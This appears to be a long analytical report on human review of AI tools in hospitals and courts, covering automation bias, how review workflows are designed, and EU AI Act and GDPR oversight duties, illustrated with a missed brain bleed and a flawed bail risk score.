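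The most convincing result concerns people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that they were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. That increase is hard to explain by judges having learned something about the defendants.

This is good evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but weaker evidence that it did so by protecting judges from blame. Judges may also have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because following it was easier than giving a reason for rejecting it during a call of a few minutes. Albright did not measure blame, and supports the blame explanation mainly with anecdotes, such as reports of New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people.

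The law also had less effect than its drafters might have hoped. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points. This 4-point increase is smaller than the 15-point increase in Albright's study at least partly because the two figures measure different things. Many defendants who get money bail pay it and go home, so sparing them the payment does not increase the number released.

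If a recommendation to release protects a judge, a recommendation to detain should make release riskier for the judge. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Kentucky's law included no recommendation to detain, so Albright's data can't test this claim. The claim matters for the man arrested for burglary because the tool recommended detaining him. A judge who released him would have had to defend that choice if he missed court again.

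### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's judges use a risk tool later, when they sentence people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but often departed from its recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac did not detect a gain in public safety or a fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the study, they reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones.

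*Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that a defendant's age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Race also predicted departures from its recommendations, but Black defendants got longer sentences. Judges who are free to depart from a tool can therefore introduce bias as well as correct mistakes.

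Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 version also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. This is hard to reconcile with the blame argument, since judges should value protection from blame as much in a tool's tenth year as in its first. Perhaps judges found that ignoring the tool rarely got them into trouble. The decline also suggests that automation bias does not necessarily grow as people get used to a tool, at least when they have strong views about the decision.

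### Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey also uses. The studies in Kentucky and Virginia had relied on policy changes. The assessment came with a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 hearings.

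They had to deal with a problem common to all research on bail, which is that nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomization gets around part of it. Let g be the share of all defendants who would behave well if given a signature bond. The judge's error rate is then

(share given a signature bond who misbehave) + (g − share given a signature bond who behave well)

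The term in the second parentheses is the share who got cash bail unnecessarily. Nobody knows g, but it should be the same whether or not the judge saw the assessment, because random assignment made the two groups alike, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's error rates with and without the assessment. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the assessment and 69.9% without it, so agreement does not necessarily show reliance. The judge had good reason to disagree with the tool. Following its recommendation every time would have led to more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent arrests, often because it recommended cash bail for people who did not need it.

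The trial covered a single judge (Harvard Gazette, 2024), so it provides little evidence about how judges differ. A larger trial has since taken place in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in which judges reviewed files remotely and made the first bail decision without a hearing. The judges read the charges, a sworn statement, usually from the arresting officer, and any criminal records they chose to look up. In randomly selected cases, they also received the Public Safety Assessment.

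The published counts from both trials allow a simple comparison of how often judges released defendants without cash bail.

| Trial | Tool's recommendation | Released, judge not shown the tool | Released, judge shown the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Release | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah | Release | 20% | 28% |
| Utah | Anything stricter | 15% | 16% |

The Utah judges were much stricter than the one in Dane County, and seeing a recommendation to release made them more lenient. The increase from 20% to 28% is about 40% in relative terms, close to Albright's estimate for Kentucky. Seeing a stricter recommendation made almost no difference. In Dane County, a recommendation of cash bail had the larger effect, which is some evidence for the untested half of the blame argument.

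However, judges in both trials received the scores and the recommendation together. A judge who released more people after seeing a low score may have felt protected from blame or been reassured about the defendant, and the trials can't separate these explanations. Imai and colleagues also warn that the raw figures do not show whether the Utah judges' decisions improved.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, writing before the Utah paper appeared, concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges and that there is no sign of over-reliance. The Utah figures suggest a slightly more than modest effect when the tool recommends release, but they support the conclusion about over-reliance. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation still refused release without cash bail in 72% of the cases where it recommended release.

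Judges who often overrule a tool are not necessarily good at spotting its mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, only some of whom did better than the tool. The judges who did better were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of how a defendant would behave. In the burglary case, a judge who distrusted risk scores in general might have released the man, but only someone who asked about the second missed court date would have found the error.

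### From one reviewer to several

All these studies tested one person working with a tool. Liu and Wu's physicians shared responsibility with developers, and in Kentucky any blame that shifted went to the legislature. None of the researchers varied the number of human reviewers or told colleagues how they would divide responsibility among themselves. Applying the results to a chain of reviewers therefore requires some guesswork.

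A colleague's report could protect the next person from blame, much as a risk score may protect a judge. The emergency physician who sent the man home could say that a radiologist had found no bleeding, though jurors might not accept that excuse. She might feel even safer than a judge with a risk score, because a radiologist is a qualified person who can be blamed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study that suggests judges also rely heavily on other people. The judges claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail but appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. The study does not show that fear of blame was the reason.

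The effect of equal responsibility among colleagues is harder to predict. The students slacked off when they had a partner, which suggests that sharing responsibility equally would make colleagues less careful, as it may have done among Liu and Wu's physicians. But a colleague, unlike a distant developer, can look at one's work and notice a mistake. The remote radiologist knows that a staff radiologist will read the same scan in the morning, and might relax or might take more care to avoid an embarrassing correction. The 2018 experiments suggest that people would take more care if they heard about corrections to their work.

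The timing of a reminder would matter too. The physicians in Liu and Wu's study saw theirs while they could still change the diagnosis. The two radiologists in the head-scan case disagreed only after the patient had left. A direct test would have two physicians read the same cases in turn, vary what they were told about who would be held responsible for a mistake, and record what each physician checked and how responsible each felt.

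## Designing the review workflow

A hospital or court decides in advance who reviews a case, in what order, and with what power to stop it. Most of these choices take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who don't get that time can do little more than sign off.

### Which cases get a second reviewer

Reviewing 600 head scans at three minutes each takes 30 reviewer-hours, and a second reading of every scan raises the total to 60. Three minutes is optimistic, since radiologists in the veterans' program spent 6 minutes 48 seconds on an unremarkable scan. At that rate, the totals would be 68 and 136 hours.

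A hospital that can't double its reading hours could use the AI tool to select scans for a second reading, as the MASAI trial did when it assigned a second radiologist only to mammograms with the top score. If Medica's results held for these 600 scans, the tool would flag roughly 80 of them, including 44 of the 51 with a bleed. Rereading those 80 takes four hours, compared with 26 hours for the other 520, only seven of which contain a bleed.

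Suppose the first reader misses 5% of flagged bleeds and 60% of unflagged ones, and the second reader does no better. Rereading the flagged scans would then find about two more bleeds. Rereading the unflagged scans would also find about two more, but it would take more than six times as much work.

However, rereading only flagged scans would not have helped the man who fell. A hospital could also reread unflagged scans from patients for whom a missed bleed is especially dangerous, such as those on blood thinners. If one unflagged scan in ten comes from someone on blood thinners, that means 52 extra readings, or 2.6 hours. The request form would need a box for blood thinners. The hospital could also reread a random sample of the remaining scans. A sample of thirty would seldom include a missed bleed, but over a year or two the hospital could use these samples to estimate how often the tool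 and the first reader miss the same bleed.

The man did get a second reading, but it came five hours after his discharge. His hospital was already paying for double review, so doing the second readings of the riskiest cases at night would not add reader-hours, although night hours are harder to staff.

In bail cases, when a recommendation to detain depends on a missed court date, requiring someone to search other counties' jail records would be more useful than requiring a second look at the same database.

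### Three minutes or 1.2 seconds

An organization can require human review and still leave almost no time for it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied using a system called PxDx. These doctors were deciding whether to pay claims, so the figure is not evidence of how radiologists read scans.

Several patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that its physicians used PxDx to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let the patients proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, given Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms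 to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

The court has not ruled on whether the patients' account is true. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 left two of the six named plaintiffs in the case. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated August 24, the two sides asked for more time to prepare. The court had not yet decided whether the two plaintiffs could represent other Cigna members.

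A hospital can avoid a similar dispute by working out how much time its staffing allows for each review. A radiologist on a ten-hour shift without breaks can give 200 scans three minutes each. If 300 scans arrive, each gets two minutes, regardless of the hospital's policy on careful review.

### Who judges first

A radiologist who records "no bleed" before seeing the tool's result has formed that opinion without the tool's influence. If a second radiologist does the same without seeing the first report, the two radiologists' errors should overlap mainly on scans that are hard for everyone. Recording an opinion first also makes it possible to remind radiologists of their responsibility when they disagree with the tool. Such reminders seemed to help the physicians in Liu and Wu's study.

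Checking the tool's result afterwards adds time. If each check takes 30 seconds, 600 scans need five more hours. Triage is a harder problem, because a radiologist who sees a scan move to the top of the list can guess that the tool flagged it. The software could also move scans up for other reasons, such as a suspected stroke, so that a scan's position would reveal less about the tool's result.

The breast-screening trials do not show whether reviewers should judge a case before or after seeing the AI's result. Radiologists in MASAI could see the result and those in ScreenTrustCAD could not, but the trials also used different numbers of readers and different rules for a second look, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of order. The order may also matter to jurors if a missed bleed leads to a lawsuit.

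Some reviewers need the earlier opinion. The emergency physician cannot do her job without the radiologist's report, and the staff radiologist has to compare his own reading with it to find discrepancies. He could still look at the scan before opening the report. A judge could record a provisional decision before looking at the risk score, though this might become a formality in a hearing that lasts only a few minutes.

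### Settling a disagreement

Suppose each radiologist misses 20% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 5% of scans without a bleed, and their errors are independent. The usual rules would give these results for the same 600 scans.

| Rule | Bleeds missed (of 51) | False alarms (of 549) | Reader-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 10 | 27 | 30 |
| Two readers, one objection is enough | 2 | 54 | 60 |
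| Two readers, an arbiter if they disagree | 5 | 4 | 63 |
| Three readers, majority | 5 | 4 | 90 |
| Three readers, one objection is enough | 0.4 | 78 | 90 |

The arbiter is a third radiologist who reads only the 69 or so scans on which the first two disagree. This gives the same results as a majority of three, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. It also saves about 27 hours. Compared with letting one objection decide, it prevents 50 false alarms but misses three more bleeds. The arbiter never sees a bleed that both of the first two readers missed. In practice, readers' errors overlap, so every rule with more than one reader would miss more bleeds than the table shows.

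A hospital can combine the rules by letting one objection keep a patient from going home and having an arbiter then decide whether there is a bleed. With most false alarms, the patient would spend a few more hours in the emergency department instead of getting a wrong diagnosis. In this example, the arbiter would still dismiss about three real bleeds, or fewer if they could order a repeat scan when unsure.

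In the bail case, the judge is already the arbiter. A supervisor who doubts the recommendation could send it to her with a note about the doubt, which would take less confidence than overriding it. She could then ask about the missed court date at the hearing, while the defendant was there to answer.

### Who may stop the process

A reviewer might want to hold back one decision or switch off the tool for everyone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) considers both for AI-assisted reading of head scans. In its plan, the radiologist can override or ignore the tool on any scan, but only senior radiologists, department leads and safety teams can suspend it. Few of them are likely to be at work at one in the morning. In the paper's plan for air traffic control, by contrast, the controllers on duty and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system themselves.

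A radiology department could copy that rule and let the on-call radiologist turn off the flags until morning. An unnecessary shutdown would do little harm in a hospital where flags barely shorten the wait for emergency scans. It would do more harm where unflagged scans wait for hours, so a hospital like that might want a second person to agree before the flags are turned off.

Neither power would have helped the man, because nobody noticed anything wrong. The emergency physician was best placed to stop his discharge, because she could keep him until morning without proving that the report was mistaken. That would be harder in a crowded department with no free bed.

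If the pretrial officer's supervisor discovers that the state database omits jail stays, overriding the recommendation corrects the error for only one defendant, and the same error may affect others across the state. The supervisor needs a way to report the fault to the organization that runs the tool, and someone there needs the authority to suspend the questions about missed court dates.

### Handing over an urgent finding

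A remote radiologist who finds blood may have to alert a physician they have never met. An electronic message is quick, but the radiologist learns only that the software sent it. By phone, the physician can repeat the finding back and say what she will do. Five minutes on the phone for each of the 51 bleeds would add about four hours to the 600 readings.

A hospital could reserve calls for findings that change treatment that night and send the rest as messages that the recipient must confirm. If nobody confirms within, say, ten minutes, the software could alert a named backup, such as the nurse in charge. Too many alerts would lead people to confirm messages without reading them, so a message about an old, harmless finding should not trigger an alert.

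Gaube and colleagues note that outside companies reading scans at night may use a different AI tool from the hospital's. Their preliminary reports should therefore name the tool and state whether it returned a result. Otherwise, a physician could mistake a processing failure for an all-clear.

The workflow should also specify how corrections reach the people who need them. When the staff radiologist finds the blood at eight, the man is at home, and a wrong telephone number could delay reaching him by an hour. The remote radiologist should hear about the correction too, both to learn from it and because expecting such feedback may encourage careful work.

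### What to log

For each scan, the hospital should keep the tool's version, score, threshold and result, the radiologist's opinion before and after seeing that result, and the time of each step. Later edits should not overwrite earlier text. Gaube and colleagues also suggest software for replaying a case, which would let an investigator see what was on the radiologist's screen.

Time stamps can identify reviewers who approve cases too quickly to be reading the files, such as one who approves a case every 1.2 seconds. But the experiment with the robot teammate suggests that time stamps cannot show whether a reviewer who spent three minutes on a case was paying attention.

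Managers might also use the times to rank radiologists by speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting AI output. A tool could also become worse at finding thin bleeds while its overall monthly accuracy hardly changed, so someone has to review individual misses as well.

In the bail case, a supervisor who had to give a written reason for agreeing with the recommendation would probably write a stock phrase. A record of which databases the supervisor opened would take no extra time and be harder to fake. Courts have begun to adopt rules for reviewing AI-assisted work in judges' chambers.

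### What oversight frameworks ask for

Gaube and colleagues developed a general framework for human oversight at a 2025 seminar that brought together researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor the AI system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The loop makes demands on three things:

- People need the skill to recognize an error, the authority to act on it and the willingness to do so.
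- Interfaces should show the relevant information early enough to use, with as little extra clicking as possible.
- Organizations have to assign the work, allow time for it and give overseers a way to pass problems on.

Review happens at three levels. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI tool on individual scans. Senior radiologists and safety teams look for patterns, perhaps weekly or monthly, and can have the tool retrained. Compliance officers and regulators check that the hospital and the manufacturer follow the rules.

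The man's hospital would fail at the first level. Gaube and colleagues expect the radiologist to weigh the tool's output against the image, the patient's history and earlier scans. The remote radiologist does not have those earlier scans and would need access to the hospital's archive, rather than more training, to see them.

The second level matters particularly for courts. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines whether courts might assign human oversight under the EU AI Act to the judges who use a tool. A judge can reject one bad recommendation but sees too few cases to notice if the tool consistently counts jail stays as missed court dates, so someone else would have to compare many cases to find the error.

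Overseers also need to stay interested. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, meaningful work and contact with other overseers.

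Radiologists might react differently because a missed bleed, unlike a wrong grade, can kill someone. Participants' frustration also doesn't show how many errors they caught. Still, the workshops are a reason to give second readers a selection of difficult scans instead of hundreds of easy ones. Gaube and colleagues tried out the framework by filling in a template for four uses of AI, including head scans. They found it workable but did not test whether it reduces missed bleeds.

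### Overseeing the overseers

Johann Laux, a legal scholar and one of Gaube's co-authors, has proposed ways to check the overseers. He calls people who can influence a decision before it is made first-degree overseers, and people who can only correct it later second-degree overseers. The remote radiologist and the emergency physician were first-degree overseers of the man's discharge. The staff radiologist was a second-degree overseer, but he would have been a first-degree one if he had read the scan before three in the morning.

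Laux assumes that either kind may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Democracies handle similar doubts about officials with elections, courts and the separation of powers, and he wants to build the same distrust into AI oversight. He sets out six principles:

1. Organizations should justify their use of oversight, ideally with evidence that the overseers can do the job.
2. Outside auditors should rotate, so that they do not depend on one client.
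3. Groups should make some decisions, to limit the influence of any one person's motives.
4. Oversight bodies should have limited powers.
5. People harmed by poor oversight should be able to challenge it.
6. The public should be able to learn how the oversight works and how well it performs.

He would also set up several second-degree bodies with similar expertise to check one another, because otherwise every overseer would need another one above them.

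The principles can conflict. An auditor who changes clients every few years may never understand any hospital's tool well. Groups can also reinforce their members' mistakes. The EU AI Act requires two reviewers for some biometric identifications, but Laux thinks two people are usually too few to improve accuracy and would add a third if accuracy were the aim.

Laux wrote mainly about public institutions, and courts can apply his ideas more easily than a small hospital whose only available auditors are colleagues. Two small hospitals could audit samples of each other's night readings. Each would have some reason to be lenient in the hope of leniency in return, so a third hospital would help too.

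### Documenting every handoff before deployment

Oversight can also fail because everyone thinks a task belongs to someone else. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, propose that a hospital should not deploy an AI tool until it has documented the whole "accountability chain". The document would name who is responsible for:

- developing the model and connecting it to the hospital's systems
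- testing it locally and monitoring it afterwards
- training users and reviewing incidents
- suspending the tool

It would also list each handoff between these people, what they must report, and whom to contact if the tool gets worse or harms someone.

One of their examples is an AI agent that drafts preliminary reports on flagged scans and decides which ones a radiologist should see first. They would require each hospital to test the agent separately, because one that performs well at an academic center may not do so at a community hospital. They would also set limits in advance on what the agent may do alone and on how badly it may perform before someone has to halt it.

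Yang and colleagues acknowledge that small hospitals would find this paperwork harder than large hospitals would, and that it could take staff away from patients. Their framework is also untested. They developed it from published sources, without consulting clinicians or patients directly.

A more serious objection is that such a document may assign blame without giving anyone control. If it named the remote radiologist as the person who must catch the tool's errors and nothing else changed, it would only create a moral crumple zone. Sterz and colleagues would not call such a radiologist an effective overseer, because a person who only seems able to intervene, for instance with a stop button that does not work, cannot reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight in general can leave people with responsibility but no power to prevent harm.

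A hospital or company is more likely to notice that nobody has a necessary power if it has to write down who is supposed to use it. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for a hiring tool, they found, without waiting for an applicant to be unfairly rejected, that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

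The reply is only partly convincing. The example shows that documentation can reveal an unassigned duty, but the company could still assign that duty to someone who cannot perform it. The hiring manager may have too many applicants and too little time to notice the tool's errors, and a clearer job description would not change that. A better document would list each duty alongside what the person responsible needs to perform it, as in this version for the overnight scan.

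| Duty | Person | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on the hospital's own scans | Head of radiology | Past scans with known outcomes, and the right to reject the tool |
| Look for missed bleeds | Staff radiologist | The logs, and paid time each week |
| Suspend the tool at night | Remote radiologist | A switch that works without a manager's approval |
| Deliver an urgent finding | Remote radiologist | A direct telephone number and a backup |
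| Review incidents | Safety officer | Records from both the hospital and the reading company |

Someone still has to check that reviewers have the means to carry out their assigned duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which are expensive. A drill would fall somewhere in between. For example, a manager could ask the remote radiologist to suspend the tool at two in the morning and see whether it stops. If it doesn't, the hospital should fix the switch or stop assigning that duty to the radiologist.

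### The overnight head scan, redesigned

With these changes, the man's visit to the emergency department might go as follows:

1. The emergency physician orders the scan and has to state on the form whether he takes blood thinners.
2. The AI tool checks the scan and raises no flag. The software hides this result from the remote radiologist for now.
3. The remote radiologist, who can open the hospital's earlier scans, records "no bleed" and only then sees the tool's result. The preliminary report names the tool and states that it ran successfully.
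4. Because the man takes blood thinners, a second remote radiologist reads the scan without seeing the first report or the tool's result.
5. If either radiologist suspects a bleed, the man stays and an on-call arbiter reads the scan. The radiologist who suspects it telephones the physician, who repeats the finding back. If she doesn't answer within ten minutes, the nurse in charge gets the call.
6. If both radiologists find nothing, the physician decides whether to discharge him. She can still keep him. If he leaves, she tells him that a final reading will follow and checks his telephone number and that of a relative.
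7. In the morning, the staff radiologist starts with patients on blood thinners who have gone home. He reads each scan before opening the preliminary reports. If he finds blood, he calls the patient and the emergency department at once, and both remote radiologists later receive the correction.
8. The hospital and the reading company keep each opinion, result and call in a shared log that nobody can overwrite.

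If one unflagged scan in ten comes from a patient on blood thinners, the second night reading adds about 2.6 hours per 600 scans to the 60 hours the hospital already spends. Committing to a reading first and making calls also add time, and the hospital has to pay for an arbiter to be available.

The man might still go home with a bleed. If the second radiologist misses 60% of unflagged bleeds, as assumed earlier, the extra reading has only a 40% chance of catching what the first one missed. If the second radiologist misses it too, the bleed could grow for five hours before the staff radiologist opens the scan at eight. The scan will be first on his list, with two phone numbers to call.

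## Legal duties to provide human review

The European Union (EU) will soon require human oversight of many AI systems in hospitals and courts, and American law has a few narrower rules. Most of these rules require an organization to provide review, but few make a particular person responsible for errors.

### Hospital and court systems that count as high-risk

The EU AI Act divides most of its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Its rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems.

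The EU AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before sale. Many medical devices meet this test, though simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves do not, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. EU device law generally puts software that informs a diagnosis in a higher class, so a tool that checks scans for bleeding would normally be high-risk.

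Other systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. The list includes AI that helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. In *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission gives as examples systems that draft judgments and systems that read the facts of a case and suggest which precedents apply. The Commission does not count software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges by workload as high-risk. It also says that a tool that checks a judge's finished draft for unresolved factual questions can be exempt, because it only improves work a person has already done.

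The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment in May 2026, treat a system's intended purpose as decisive, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system performs a minor task, such as preparatory work.

Under the same draft, tools that estimate the likelihood of reoffending for criminal courts are high-risk. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but not tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. The facts behind a reasonable suspicion of burglary would normally qualify.

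A European version of the bail tool might still fall outside the rules. The score that led to the man's detention predicted missed court dates, not crimes, so it would have to qualify under another entry on the list, perhaps as a tool that helps judges interpret facts. It also might not be AI in the legal sense. The Act's definition depends on a system's ability to infer, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote. The Public Safety Assessment's designers used data to choose its points, so the question is open to argument, but a court could conclude that such a simple sum is not AI.

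### When the duties begin

The oversight duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, including those in courts, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

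Some older systems may never have to comply. If a head-scan tool is already on the market in August 2028, the rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design, and the manufacturer can keep selling the same model to new hospitals. Whether such a tool ever has to comply will depend largely on which software updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most court tools, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same.

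The Commission may also limit the Act's requirements for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection, and it has to specify which ones by August 2, 2027. It can limit Article 14, on the design of oversight, but not Article 26, on deployers. The Commission could therefore reduce what a manufacturer must build into a tool without reducing what a hospital must do when using it.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a larger change in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to products in Section B. The July regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

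### Duties of providers and deployers

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
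- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself. In the 2000 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, awareness did not help students notice what the automated aid had missed, a problem the remote radiologist also had.

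Article 26, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

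Deployers must make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control it. A court service that took its records from another agency's database might not control them. In the bail case, this duty might therefore not cover the missing jail record that caused the error.

Anyone who uses a system listed in Annex III to help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. A separate directive governs disclosure when the purpose is law enforcement. The requirement does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only as a product, so it would not give the man who fell a right to learn that software had checked his scan.

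### Competence, training and authority

The Act does not define these three words. One of its recitals, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, treats adequate AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence. The July regulation weakened the Act's general duty on literacy. Organizations must now support their employees' learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers. A hospital that offered its radiologists a course on the tool would meet the general duty but could still break Article 26 if the radiologist it chose as overseer did not understand what a missing flag meant.

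Training presumably has to cover the particular tool as well as AI in general. A radiologist can't judge how far to trust an all-clear without knowing how many bleeds the tool misses and which kinds.

The list of abilities in Article 14 is the best guide to what authority an overseer needs. A person who cannot reject the tool's output has no real authority over it. The remote radiologist can reject it on any scan. If only a department head can switch off the tool, the hospital also needs to assign oversight to her or him, and someone who can switch it off has to be available at night. The emergency physician could not be an overseer, because she usually doesn't see the output.

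"Necessary support" could include enough time to read each scan, but the Act sets no minimum. It also lets deployers decide how to organize the work. A hospital could assign oversight to a radiologist at the remote reading company. If the company used the tool under its own authority, it would be a deployer too, and the hospital and the company might each assume that the other was overseeing the tool.

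An organizational chart can show who reports to whom, but not whether the overseer has been trained or can stop the system at 2 a.m. Companies often assume that such a chart proves compliance, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act requires more than one reviewer only in Article 14(5), which applies to remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover medical diagnosis or bail.

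The requirement for a second person also has a large exception. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

The Act does little to ensure that the two people judge independently, although the word "separately" suggests that they should. Recital 73, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows them to come from the same organization or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It also suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record the two checks. The rule does not prevent the second person from seeing the first person's answer, and both start from the same proposed match.

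If each person would wrongly confirm one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm one in a hundred. If the second person always follows the first, both will confirm one in ten, and the log will look the same in either case. Choosing people from different organizations might make the second less deferential, but it would not help much if both looked at the same blurred photograph. Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram study suggests that a second reader who sees the first reader's marks provides much less than an independent check.

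The rule still gives each person a veto, so it is more demanding than a requirement that someone be available to intervene. But it protects only against false matches. If the system fails to recognize a wanted person, there is no identification to verify. A similar rule for head scans would require two radiologists to confirm a flagged bleed, but it would not help the man whose scan had no flag. In the bail case, the pretrial officer and the supervisor could serve as the two people and both confirm the score from the same faulty database.

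### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

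European data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve every result. In their view, the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so someone who approved each case in 1.2 seconds would probably not qualify.

The problem is harder when one organization calculates a score and another makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in case C-634/21 in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavorable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

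The court disagreed, in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in Article 22, and calculating a score can be one.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score itself therefore affected the applicant significantly.

Calculating the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court left the German court to decide whether national law authorized the scoring.

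A pretrial score is similar, since an officer or agency produces it and a judge decides. But the GDPR does not cover the work of police and criminal courts in prosecuting offenses. Directive 2016/680 restricts solely automated decisions there, and the SCHUFA case was not about that directive. A European defendant would have to persuade a court to apply the SCHUFA reasoning to the directive. An American defendant could not use either law.

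The defendant would also have to show that the decision relied heavily on the score. The trials in Utah and Dane County make that doubtful, because judges there departed from the tool's recommendation far too often to have followed it in "almost all cases". The argument would be stronger where judges approved recommendations without a real hearing, or where a supervisor's routine approval settled the matter before the judge saw the file.

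If the reasoning did apply, it could help the man arrested for burglary, because the agency that produced his score might have to explain it and hear his objection to the second missed court date.

The judgment is less relevant to the head scan, because the emergency physician relied heavily on a radiologist's opinion, and Article 22 does not cover human opinions. It would cover a hospital that sent patients home based on the tool's result alone.

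### American rules on decision support and insurance

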